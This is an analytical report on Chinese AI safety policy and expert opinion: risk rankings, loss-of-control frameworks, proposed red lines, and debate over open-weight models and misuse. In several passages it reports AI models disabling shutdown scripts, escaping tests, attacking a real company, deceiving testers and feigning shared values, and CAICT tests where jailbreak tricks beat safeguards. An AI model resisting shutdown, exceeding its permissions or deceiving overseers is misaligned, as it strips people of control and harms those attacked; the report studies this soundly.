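Two days later the industry ministry issued a more forceful notice. IT之家's *工信部加强智能体终端设备进网管理，规范终端与智能体适配* (2026) reports that phones, tablets and wearable devices with built-in agents must pass compatibility checks as part of network access testing. To upgrade agents on devices already in use, a manufacturer must submit a plan and then a report, and it can fully offer the upgrade only after an expert review. The notice also bars agents from operating an app without its developer's consent. These checks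 could catch an agent that exceeds its permissions on a phone, but they would do little about a model that copies itself between data centres.

### How CAICT ranks the risk

In a November 2025 report, CAICT suggested ranking AI risks by the severity of the harm, its likelihood, and the maturity of the technology, according to a summary by AI Safety in China. It gave medium priority to data leaks from chatbots in certain industries, because it considered the harm relatively low but likely, and the technology mature. It gave medium-low priority to loss of control over artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match humans across most intellectual work. CAICT rated the harm from this as very severe, but considered it unlikely in the near term and the technology immature. It recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

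The same category includes AI that becomes self-aware. CAICT gives the example of agents conversing in a non-human language. That could make agents harder to supervise, but it is poor evidence of self-awareness.

A risk can rank very differently under CAICT's rule than under an expected-loss calculation, which multiplies the probability of an event by the damage it would do. Suppose a ministry scores each of CAICT's three variables from 1 to 5 and adds the scores (both the scale and the addition are invented for this example).

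| Invented figures | Data leaks from chatbots | Loss of control over AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 2 | 5 |
| Likelihood | 5 | 1 |
| Maturity of the technology | 5 | 1 |
| **Priority score** | **12** | **7** |
| Probability in one year | 90% | 0.1% |
| Damage if it happens | 1 billion yuan | 100 trillion yuan |
| **Expected loss in one year** | **0.9 billion yuan** | **100 billion yuan** |

Data leaks rank first by priority score, but loss of control is more than 100 times as serious by expected loss. This is partly because a five-point scale compresses large differences. In this example, the damage from loss of control is 100,000 times greater but adds only three points. Immature technology also counts twice, since it lowers the likelihood score by making the event unlikely and lowers the maturity score directly. Even if both scores rose to 3, loss of control would score 11 and still rank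 below data leaks.

Expected loss has its own weakness, because it depends on a probability that nobody knows. If the chance of losing control were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the expected loss would fall to 0.1 billion yuan and data leaks would rank first again. Loss of control ranks above data leaks only if its probability is higher than about nine in a million, and no available evidence can settle whether it is.

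The purpose of CAICT's method, deciding where to introduce governance measures first, is also sensible. Officials can write a testable rule against data leaks today, but they would struggle to write one for a technology that does not exist yet. The danger is that they could not correct the rules after a permanent loss of control. Monitoring helps only if it gives enough warning, and it might not in the case of the sudden "leap" described in TC260's version 2.0.

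CAICT's medium-low ranking applies to AGI, not to agents that misbehave now. CAICT reserves high priority for severe and likely risks that already appear in current systems. An agent that breaks out of a test and attacks a real company would probably be a high priority. The ranking predates the incidents of 2026, so CAICT might rank the risk from AGI differently today.

### How seriously Beijing takes the risk

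There is evidence beyond Xi's speech that China takes loss of control seriously. TC260, which Sheehan and Singer describe as China's most influential AI standards body, has included this risk in three successive frameworks. The mandatory agent standard has a schedule number and named drafters, which takes more commitment than a speech. In August, the diplomat Sun Xiaobo told a United Nations meeting that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation. In September, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun urged governments to strengthen safeguards promptly to prevent AI from "getting out of control", as ETV Bharat reported.

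Sceptics can reply that these measures are mostly advice, plans or rules for consumer products. None of them requires the developer of a frontier model to show that it can control the model before training or deploying it. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a 2025 paper, notes that TC260's framework called for "consensus-based guidelines" on catastrophic risks. A year later, in version 3.0, TC260 was still calling for research into them.

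China's State Council first announced plans for a general AI law in 2023, but later legislative plans have been vaguer. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, complains that the existing rules are fragmented, badly coordinated and weakly implemented. He wants the State Council to have explicit authority to suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk AI technologies, with strict conditions to prevent abuse. His proposal suggests that the council does not clearly have this power now.

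The Chinese government can probably put pressure on a company without a special law, so the absence of a statute matters less in China than it would in a country with weaker executive power. But informal pressure works only if someone notices the danger and knows who should act, and Zhou's complaint about unclear authority is a reason to doubt that this would happen quickly. A better defense of Beijing is that Washington has also relied largely on voluntary commitments, so a lack of binding duties doesn't show that Beijing is unusually indifferent.

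A draft rule of 16 October 2026 comes closer to regulating frontier models as such. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, explains it in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*. Companies would need a licence to export a frontier model if it met any one of several criteria, including at least two trillion parameters, at least 10²⁶ computing operations in training, or a place in the top ten of a leaderboard. The draft would ban the export of AI that is highly capable of cyberattacks, escaping sandboxes and copying itself, unless it was already public. Chinese officials evidently believe they can define and measure these abilities. However, the draft restricts only exports, so a company could still build and run such AI in China. This suggests more concern about security and strategic advantage than about humans losing control.

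Broader legislation may follow. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at the planning agency, said the agency was speeding up work on laws and safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, according to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn*. Developers and operators would have to disclose safety hazards, incidents and vulnerabilities. Compulsory incident reports would give regulators evidence that they now get partly from industry reports. Wang also promised transition periods and room for experiments to reduce the burden on companies, so the effect will depend on the final text. In December the industry ministry proposed a mandatory standard for humanoid robots, but it deals mainly with privacy and emotional dependence, according to IT之家's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (2026).

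The government's push for rapid adoption is a second reason for scepticism. This year's government work report called for faster promotion of agents and new smart devices. A national plan aims to raise their adoption rate from 40% in 2025 to more than 90% by 2030, but Biometric Update's *China looks to bring AI agents into the digital identity rulebook* points out that the plan doesn't explain how officials calculate the figure. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) describes the policy as a flywheel, in which innovation and applications drive each other.

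This policy increases the chance of operational loss of control, because each additional agent with access to files, payments or machinery may misuse it. Another problem is that many agents will be in use before the mandatory standard takes effect. At a conference in July, officials promoted agents that work together across companies and platforms while the security rules for such networks were still incomplete, according to 第一财经's *智能体互联网从概念走向落地* (2026).

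Wen Yuheng, the legal scholar who has explained version 3.0 in Chinese media, sees no conflict between the two aims. He argues in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that safety does not stifle innovation, and that innovation without it could become destructive. This is reasonable in general, but it doesn't settle what to do when a safety test would delay a profitable product. The adoption target is easier to defend because it concerns the use of devices and agents, and a country could put an agent on every phone without training a model capable of seizing power. But Chinese companies are also pursuing more powerful models. Alibaba has promised future models with five to ten trillion parameters, several times the threshold in the draft export rule.

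The evidence is strongest for the smaller kind of *shikong* (loss of control), in which AI agents misbehave. The government is preparing compulsory requirements to address this and already checks some devices that contain agents. For AI that competes with humanity, it has described a scenario, stated a principle and promised vigilance, but these texts do not specify what would make it stop a project.

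The Standard reports that Chinese policymakers generally regard AI as powerful but governable, and believe that standards, regulation and state oversight can contain its risks. That belief would explain why Beijing warns about loss of control while promoting rapid adoption. But it depends on tests that show how a model really behaves, and TC260 itself now lists deceiving testers among the flaws of current models.

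## What scientists in Asia say about extinction and superintelligence

Superintelligence is hypothetical AI that would go beyond AGI and far outperform the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Chinese officials warn that AI might one day compete with humanity for control, but say little about why it would harm people. Scientists in China and Japan have tried to explain this, and some conclude that it would not harm people.

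### Zeng Yi's argument

Zeng Yi directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In 2023 he told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction in the short term as well as the long term, according to quotations collected by MIRI. He returned to the subject in April 2026 on a panel that the US senator Bernie Sanders convened. Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* includes a transcript. Taken together, his remarks form this argument:

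1. A superintelligence may be as far above humans as humans are above ants.
2. Humans often treat weaker animals cruelly, and AI learns from data that records human cruelty.
3. Nobody has given a superintelligence a practical reason to protect humans, and finding one may take decades.
4. Nobody has scientific evidence of a way to keep such a system safe.
5. People may hand decisions to AI, or fail to notice in time that they need to intervene.

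Zeng concludes that developers should stop pursuing superintelligence for now. The third and fourth premises are the strongest, because they describe what researchers do not know. They justify caution, but they do not show that extinction is likely.

The second premise, that AI mirrors people and learned its bad behaviour from them, is more doubtful. Zeng infers it from his institute's work, which sorted threats from AI into 94 classes and found a counterpart in human society for each one. But a model might disable its shutdown script because it could not finish its task if someone switched it off. Bostrom and others have made the usual Western argument that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to keep running and gather resources. If they are right, removing all cruelty from the training data would not remove the danger.

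Zeng also cites Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing to suggest that nobody may ever prove an AI completely safe. This argument is weaker than it sounds. Their results show that no single method can answer every safety question about every program, but engineers can still prove some things about a particular program.

He does not think a catastrophe requires superintelligence. People who believe today's chatbots understand them may trust systems that only process information, and nobody knows when or how those systems will fail.

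### Other warnings from China

Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. In a 2024 speech in Shanghai, he compared AI to a new species far more powerful than humans and said that if people do nothing, "we are going to be eliminated" (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*). He gave no date or probability. A year later he warned that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people. Yao is not hostile to the technology. He heads Tsinghua's College of AI and runs an undergraduate programme whose graduates have gone on to leading AI start-ups.

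In 2023, Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the internet company Baidu who is now at Tsinghua, signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. It calls for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Zeng also signed it. Zhang's signature does not show how he thinks extinction would happen.

Xue Lan, a Tsinghua scholar of technology policy, and Yao both helped write a 2024 article in *Science* that warned of an "irreversible loss of human control". On Sanders's panel, Xue talked mainly about institutions. He said international efforts are fragmented because the risks are uncertain, technology moves faster than rules, and rivalry keeps the major AI powers from cooperating.

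Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, told the 2025 World AI Conference that AI is starting to improve itself. Once it runs its own training, he said, it could develop beyond what people can predict or control, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). Three months earlier he had briefed the Politburo, the 24 officials at the top of the Communist Party. The official summary of that meeting called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, which Xi also called for in 2026. Zheng may have influenced this wording, but there is no public record of what he told the leaders.

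Zhou Bowen, director of the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, is more concerned with the pace of development. Under his "45-degree law", safety should improve as fast as capability, so that a graph of one against the other rises at 45 degrees. He has also proposed five levels of AGI, each with its own safety standards. At level four, AI would outperform 99% of human experts in many fields.

The law expresses a sensible priority but is hard to apply, because the angle of the line depends on the units and nobody has a common unit for safety and capability. Even with a common unit, equal progress would preserve any existing gap. The laboratory has done more concrete work with Concordia AI, including a framework of warning signs and limits against which its researchers tested 18 models. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* praises the laboratory's safety research,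 but finds that the training of its "safe by design" model, SafeWork-R1, does not obviously differ from that of other models.

### Scientists who reject the risk or rank it low

Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo, who later chaired the Japanese government's AI Strategy Council, argued in a 2015 book that AI would not conquer humanity. His argument runs as follows:

1. A human being combines intelligence with life.
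2. The desire to survive and reproduce comes from being alive, not from being intelligent.
3. The will to conquer others grows out of that desire.
4. Engineers may manage to build intelligence, but building life is much harder.

Matsuo concludes that an intelligent machine would have no wish to conquer anyone. He is probably right that intelligence alone does not produce ambition. However, his third premise is open to doubt, because a machine with no desire to live might still seize resources to complete a task. Some models have disabled a shutdown script or broken out of a test, which suggests that a task can be enough to make AI resist its operators. None of these incidents shows a desire to conquer, and Matsuo wrote before AI agents were in wide use. His argument also leaves out people deliberately using AI to kill, and power passing gradually to machines without anyone resisting.

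Zhang Bo, who helped found China's AI field at Tsinghua in 1978, gives more weight to a present danger of AI than to a distant one. In 2022 he said that researchers had expected to lose control of robots only when machines approached human intelligence, but had "already lost control" while machines were still rudimentary. He meant that neural networks are unreliable and hard to explain. He emphasised bias and deepfake fraud, and at the time dismissed the risk that people would use AI to create weapons. Logogram points out that Zhang is also chief scientist of a company that sells AI security, which gives him a commercial reason to stress such flaws.

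Kyunghyun Cho, a South Korean computer scientist who works at New York University, told the news site VentureBeat in 2023 that talk of extinction distracts from the real benefits and harms of existing AI. This objection does not show that extinction is impossible.

Some Chinese technologists question how close the danger is, but not whether it exists. According to *China is scared of AI* (Chan, 2026), Chinese AI companies believe that the takeoff of self-improving AI is still far away, because their computing power is limited and their progress has been slower. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, has wondered whether Chinese AI is advanced enough to encounter the risks that American developers debate. He suggested that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" before they could feel those risks too (*What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, The Korea Times, 2026).

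A Chinese company could reasonably use this argument to decide which of its models to worry about first. The argument is less reassuring for China as a whole, because an American system that escaped human control could do harm there too.

### Building morality into machines

Zeng wants a "super altruistic" AI whose compassion, empathy and moral intuition lead it to look after a weaker species. This is more ambitious than most Western proposals, which aim to keep AI under human control or make it follow human intentions. On Sanders's panel, the computer scientist David Krueger of the University of Montreal cited humans' treatment of other animals as a warning. Zeng drew a more hopeful lesson, saying that people could learn to treat animals better and so set a better example for AI.

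Zeng imagines a "symbiotic society" of humans, AI, animals and other living things, and asks whether humans need to remain at the top of the pyramid. This is hard to reconcile with the official principle that AI must always remain under human control. He draws partly on Wang Yangming, a Ming dynasty philosopher who taught that knowledge and action are one. Outside China, the Canada-based AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has also suggested making machines that care, by giving AI something like maternal instincts.

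Zeng admits that current AI has no real understanding of good and evil, so his plan depends on a scientific breakthrough. The plan also requires a way to tell real altruism from imitation. Singer and colleagues cite developers' reports of models that pretended to share human values, and a superintelligence might pretend more convincingly. An AI that cared about every living thing could also decide to restrict humans for the sake of other species.

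Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, said in 2015 that he hoped a "superbrain" would be less narrow-minded than people, and that humanity could overcome its physical limits by merging into its evolution. He acknowledged that the superbrain might turn out to be an angel or a devil. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, but he has since said that society should strengthen its defences rather than weaken AI. Logogram notes that his academy has not produced much safety research.

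Zhang Bo is more sceptical that machines can be both intelligent and obedient. He thinks intelligent machines need some freedom and initiative, so people cannot expect to control them completely. If he is right, officials who promise both ever more intelligent AI and permanent human control will eventually have to compromise on one of them.

In Japan, the AI researcher Hiroshi Yamakawa has considered whether advanced AI could protect humanity from extinction. In *Peacekeeping Conditions for an Artificial Intelligence Society* (2019), he starts from the danger that new technology lets a few destructive people threaten everyone's survival. He proposes a network of intelligent agents that would help keep the peace, and argues that conflicts among such agents would be easier to eliminate than those among humans. However, agents powerful enough to stop a war would also be hard for people to overrule.

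### Joint statements and proposed limits

The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together senior scientists from China and the West since 2023, with Yao as one of the main conveners. At their meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed five red lines. No AI should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval;
- unduly increase its own power;
- substantially help people to design weapons of mass destruction;
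- carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about its ability to do any of these things.

Four of these limits concern what AI does on its own, and the fifth, on weapons, is mainly about human misuse. The other limits depend on the one on deception, because regulators cannot enforce them if a model hides what it can do.

At the fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, the participants issued the Shanghai Consensus. They asked frontier developers to give assurance that their systems are safe, governments to commit to verifiable red lines, and funders to invest in AI that is safe by design. The signatories included Yao, Xue, Hinton, Bengio and the former diplomat Fu Ying, as well as Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese AI company Stepfun. Earlier statements had placed most of the risk in the future, but Concordia AI notes that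 this one describes some systems as already able and inclined to undermine their creators' control.

The superintelligence statement of October 2025 went further, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. On Sanders's panel, Zeng named himself, Xue and the American physicist Max Tegmark among its backers. Zeng also said that he does not oppose powerful AI as such. His hope for an altruistic superintelligence is compatible with the ban, because the ban would end once both conditions were met.

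A month later the World Internet Conference presented *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity*, a report that Zeng led with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. Zeng, Wang and colleagues write that AI could threaten "even human survival" as it advances towards AGI and possibly superintelligence. Their examples are failures of energy, transport or financial systems, and autonomous weapons that lead to military miscalculation.

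The report recommends an international consensus on preventing loss of control, global monitoring of frontier models, and shared rules for computing power, data and open-source algorithms. It also proposes emergency procedures that would let countries jointly suspend risky experiments, cut off funding or halt a deployment. These procedures are modeled on the World Health Organization's emergency committee on epidemics. The report does not specify how much danger would justify a suspension or how to enforce one against a major power.

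The contributors include people from Alibaba, Tencent, MiniMax and CAICT, as well as academics in Britain, Germany and Brazil. Some only supplied comments, so their involvement does not show that all these companies would accept a suspension. Much of the report concerns the United Nations and fairer access to AI. Like TC260, Zeng and colleagues object to export controls, though they want shared international rules for computing power.

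### China's counterpart to an AI safety institute

Some of the same scientists helped create the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). They became interested in a national body after Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes at Bletchley in 2023. At a conference in Beijing in June 2024, Tegmark raised the idea of a Chinese institute, and several Chinese panellists welcomed it. In July, the Communist Party's leaders set a goal of creating a system to supervise AI safety.

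Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then appeared to compete for the role, and several websites claimed to represent a Chinese institute. Forming a network solved this without the government having to choose one group. Fu Ying presented the network in February 2025 at an event alongside the Paris summit. Five months later Huo Fupeng, an official of the economic planning agency, confirmed that the network's founders had government support.

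Members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and CCID. Tsinghua provides the address and telephone number. CCID, an industrial research centre under the industry ministry, is an odd choice, since it has little history in AI safety and coordinates bodies such as the semiconductor industry association. Singer and colleagues suggest it may be there to represent the interests of industrial development.

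CnAISDA can speak for China abroad, advise officials and bring experts together. In July 2025 it organised the first main session on safety at the World AI Conference. At the session, an industry alliance released updated voluntary safety commitments, which 22 Chinese companies have now signed. The new text covers the abuse of AI in high-risk settings, but no longer mentions agents or robots by name.

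As of June 2025, Singer and colleagues could find no dedicated staff, research team or budget at CnAISDA. Britain's institute had started with about £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA did not test models itself, although some of its members did, and it had no apparent power to stop a release. Its influence therefore depends on whether officials listen to its members.

A document that CnAISDA shared in Paris refers to "catastrophic or existential risks" in both English and Chinese. The English version calls for "early warning thresholds" for systems that pose such risks, but the Chinese version calls only for early warning. Thresholds would commit governments to deciding in advance what level of danger is unacceptable. CnAISDA's name also puts safety before development in English but after it in Chinese.

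### Do Chinese and American experts agree?

Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, disputes the claim that China does not care about AI safety in a Time magazine article, *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.* He also discussed how the two countries compare on *Chinese AI*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. According to the host's summary, Chinese and American researchers both worry about weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, but those in China pay less attention to when AGI will arrive and more to practical uses.

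The evidence supports the claim as a description of the dangers that safety specialists study. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research, much like Western frameworks for frontier AI. Prominent scientists from both countries agreed on specific limits in the joint statements. Xiao also reports in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* that experts on the two sides still discuss the risks seriously.

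But people who attend these meetings are probably already worried, and Tse himself signed the Shanghai Consensus. Singer and colleagues describe CnAISDA's outlook as a minority position in Chinese AI policy.

Chan offers the strongest evidence against Tse. He writes that fear of extinction is not central to Chinese policymaking or part of the country's tech culture, and that founders of Chinese AI companies do not warn of it. Zhu's signature on the Shanghai Consensus is an exception, so Chan overstates his case. However, the companies believe self-improving AI will take off much later than Americans expect, which is a disagreement about the risk itself, not just its framing. Someone who expects the takeoff within two years has a strong reason to slow down now, while a company that thinks it is decades away has more reason to catch up with its American competitors.

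## Catastrophic misuse and open-weight models

Catastrophic misuse means people deliberately using AI to kill or severely harm very many others, for example by making a pathogen or shutting down a country's power grid. Ordinary crime, such as using a chatbot to write malicious code and empty a shop's bank account, also misuses AI but harms few people. Catastrophic misuse also differs from loss of control, in which an AI acts outside human direction. An agent that attacks a power station on a terrorist's orders is still under human control, so the attack is misuse.

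Hacking can range from ordinary crime to catastrophe. According to the International AI Safety Report, underground marketplaces already sell ready-made AI tools that let less skilled criminals carry out cyberattacks. A tool that locks one clinic's files for ransom may also work on hundreds of hospitals.

Developers usually try to prevent misuse by training models to refuse dangerous requests and by monitoring how customers use them. Both methods are much weaker for open-weight models, because anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, and run or modify the model themselves. China's leading AI companies publish the weights of many of their best models, so the Chinese government has to decide how much of this to allow.

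### Weapons knowledge in Chinese documents

TC260's warning in version 2.0 of its framework about losing control over weapons knowledge makes some sense. Governments restrict the materials for such weapons, but they also benefit from how few people know how to make them. A model that explained each step would weaken that barrier. Sheehan and Singer found growing concern in this version about the abuse of open-source models, and Geopolitechs lists small open-source models, which made AI easier to obtain, among the developments that prompted it.

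In November 2025, an arms control white paper from China's State Council Information Office called the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals, which have both industrial and military uses, "increasingly prominent". AI Safety in China believes this was the first policy document directly from the central government to highlight the problem. The white paper's sections on nuclear, biological and cyber matters do not mention dangers from AI. This is only weak evidence that Beijing considers those dangers less serious, because China had recently co-hosted a workshop on AI and chemicals with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and may have wanted to draw attention to it. In September 2026, China's AI regulator also flagged risks from combining AI with biology, AI Safety in China reported.

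Xiao Xi, a dean at Jilin University in China, warns that models with their safeguards removed could help terrorists obtain and reconstruct dangerous biological materials. She adds that the Biological Weapons Convention has no binding way to verify that states comply. According to AI Safety in China, Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University said in a December 2025 lecture that the threat of AI misuse for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons had already risen from "low" to "medium".

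Chinese institutions have published more detail on cyberattacks. In version 3.0 of the framework, TC260 writes that attackers can now carry out complex attacks by giving AI instructions in ordinary language, and can build and spread autonomous cyberweapons. Defences that rely on fixed rules and samples of earlier attacks may fail. It also expects uneven progress in AI to upset the balance of cybersecurity between the strong and the weak.

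In November 2025, CAICT published a report on its tests of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). Non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. The models refused fewer than 40% of requests that used advanced tricks to get past their safeguards. CAICT rated two models as high risk and nine as medium risk. The report did not discuss biological or chemical weapons. CAICT added misuse in dangerous fields to its safety benchmark in February 2026, but the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new benchmark.

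### How Concordia AI measures the risk

Concordia AI launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in late 2025. It covers models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. Some tests measure capability, such as whether a model can exploit a software flaw or correct a laboratory procedure. Others measure safety, such as whether the model refuses harmful requests, resists attempts to trick it and answers honestly.

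Concordia combines the results into a Risk Index, which rises with capability and falls with safety. A very capable model with strong safeguards can therefore have a lower index than a weaker model that answers anything. Concordia also lists the models for which no other model is both more capable and less safe. A model that scores 60 for capability and 50 for safety, for example, would not make the list if another scored 70 and 40. Most of the models on the list were reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. They were far more capable than other models but about equally safe.

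In the first report, covering the third quarter of 2025, the highest index had risen within a year by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. Four models outperformed human experts at finding errors in biological procedures. Few models had strong safeguards. On one test of harmful biology questions, 15% refused more than 80% of the questions, while 35% refused fewer than 20%.

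OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models kept a low risk index throughout. DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax peaked early in cyber, biological and chemical risk and then improved, while Tencent's Hunyuan rose steeply in biological risk.

By May 2026 Concordia found that safeguards against misuse were improving, while safety against loss of control had stagnated. It launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July at the World AI Conference. In August it reported in its newsletter, AI Safety in China, that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. If the new version changed the tests or the scoring, that may account for part of the increase.

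The index is useful for comparing models, but it does not measure the probability of an attack. Its scores also depend on which tests Concordia chooses. In the first report, the best score was 91.7 on a test of exploiting software flaws but only 40 on a set of hacking challenges. In 2025, researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory and elsewhere built a more realistic test, PACEbench, and none of the seven models they tried got past real cyber defences. Those results are too old to describe late-2026 models, but they show how much a score depends on the difficulty of the test.

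Concordia's first report found open-weight models about as safe overall as proprietary ones, though notably worse on biological risks. But a test of refusals measures a model as its developer released it, and someone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards. An open-weight model may therefore be easier to misuse than a proprietary model with the same score.

The risk management framework that Concordia wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory sets out what a developer should do in response to such measurements. It also covers collusion between AI systems and persuasion. It defines a "yellow line" as an early warning and a "red line" as an intolerable threshold. Below the yellow line, developers may deploy a model routinely and keep monitoring it. Between the lines, they should strengthen its safeguards and control its deployment. Past the red line, they should suspend development,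 deployment or both. None of the models in the 2025 tests crossed a red line. The developer of an open-weight model would have to find out before release whether it crosses one, because the developer cannot suspend the use of copies that others have downloaded.

### Arguments for publishing weights

One argument for open-weight models is that they let people use and adapt a strong model even if they cannot afford an expensive subscription or their country has no AI company. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* found that Chinese developers prioritize models that need relatively little computing power and that users can adapt to many purposes. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones in 2025.

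Open weights also let outsiders inspect a model. TC260 criticises closed models because the company that makes one designs its safeguards alone, under rules that outsiders can hardly audit. It also says that users cannot adjust these safeguards, which may mistake legitimate requests for harmful ones.

This last fault caused trouble in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Hugging Face tried to investigate the breach with leading American models, but their safeguards blocked its requests. It used Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 instead, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai concludes that an open world needs "an open shield" as well as open attack surfaces. One successful investigation supports this but does not show that defenders gain more than attackers from open-weight models.

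Independence from foreign suppliers probably matters most to Beijing. The legal scholars Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei argue that a country using a foreign closed model sends its data abroad, cannot oversee the system and may lose access at any time. A domestic closed model keeps the data at home and permits oversight, but its owner could still cut off the service. An organisation with the weights can run the model offline, even on classified data.

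Washington then gave this argument some support. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable models, according to RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department soon revoked the order, as a Shenzhen trade bulletin noted on 6 July. Because the order applied to foreigners in general, it would also have shut out companies in Japan, South Korea, India and Singapore.

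### Arguments against, and how well the replies work

The main objection to publishing a model's weights is that it cannot be undone. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI, points out that users can retrain a model to bypass its safeguards and that nobody can recall it after release. TC260 identifies the same problems and adds that a developer who discovers a flaw cannot fix every copy. In an evaluation described by The Next Web (*Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*), GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind the leading American models in capability but far behind in safety.

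A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing model weights changes little, because most people lack the computing power to run the biggest models on a threatening scale. This argument is reasonable for mass cyberattacks, which may need thousands of copies of a model working at once, but less convincing for biological weapons, where a small group might need only a few hundred good answers. Attackers can also rent computers, and the cost of running a given model tends to fall over time.

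Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Anthropic had a team of security experts and enormous computing power when it used its Mythos model to find serious software flaws. Webster argues that an attacker would need similar resources to benefit fully from an open release. This is probably true of the most difficult attacks, but CAICT's tests suggest that non-experts can already obtain simpler attack code. With biological weapons, the fear is that AI might replace some of the missing expertise.

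Developers can build protection into the weights by keeping dangerous material out of the training data or by making a model harder to retrain for harmful purposes. Chinese researchers have published work on removing harmful knowledge and on defending against malicious retraining, according to AI Safety in China. Leaving out data seems more promising for biology than for hacking. A model can be useful without knowing how to make a pathogen more infectious, but finding a software flaw to repair it takes almost the same skill as finding one to exploit it.

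Some Chinese experts also told Webster that China has time to react. If its open models are about six months behind the American frontier, American companies should encounter new dangers first, and Chinese officials could then block the next Chinese release. This depends on the Americans noticing the danger and disclosing it in time. The gap may also be smaller for hacking. Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026) reports Z.ai's claim that its GLM-5.3 beat Mythos 5 on an important cybersecurity benchmark. However, a US and British government analysis rated the offensive cyber abilities of recent Chinese models significantly below those of the best American ones.

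The case for open release is stronger for coding models than for models with detailed weapons knowledge. Wide access to a coding model helps defenders as well as attackers, because defenders can use it to find and fix flaws before an attack. Wide access to instructions for making a pathogen would help attackers quickly, while a vaccine might take months. Someone could therefore support open models in general and still accept a ban on a few of them.

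### Partial limits on release

Several Chinese legal scholars have proposed limits of this kind. Huang Li wants a "negative list" that would bar companies from publishing weights that could help people figure out how to make biological or chemical weapons, or find vulnerabilities in computer systems. The rule on vulnerabilities would probably cover most strong coding models, including those that defenders use.

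Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers of regulation at a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May 2026. Developers of basic open-source technology would only file with regulators. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls, and technology vital to national security would generally stay closed. At Tongji University, Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe argue that open models do not urgently need regulation yet but soon might if capabilities jump. They propose grading models by capability and how widely they circulate, and setting up a permanent centre to assess the models' risks and track their spread.

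Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 but delayed publishing the weights because of cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The company said the model had found vulnerabilities in widely used software, including the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. It offered to let open-source maintainers have a GLM model scan their code for bugs.

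A delay like this gives defenders time to fix flaws before attackers get the same tool. It helps less if software owners are slow to install the fixes, and not at all with flaws that people later find using the published model. Z.ai acknowledged that it would have no control over how people modify GLM-5.3 once the weights were public.

Despite its safeguards, Moonshot's Kimi K3 attempted offensive hacking in an evaluation by the US and British governments. In October, AI Safety in China reported that Kimi was limiting offensive cyber use. Such limits can work on an online service, where the company can refuse requests and close accounts, but they would not restrict someone running a downloaded copy.

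Chinese officials could have stopped the release of models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so Webster concludes that they did not consider it an unacceptable risk. He thinks a major cyberattack or a demonstration that AI can help make a pathogen might change their minds. Even then, they might demand better safeguards instead of banning open weights.

### The state security minister and American cyber models

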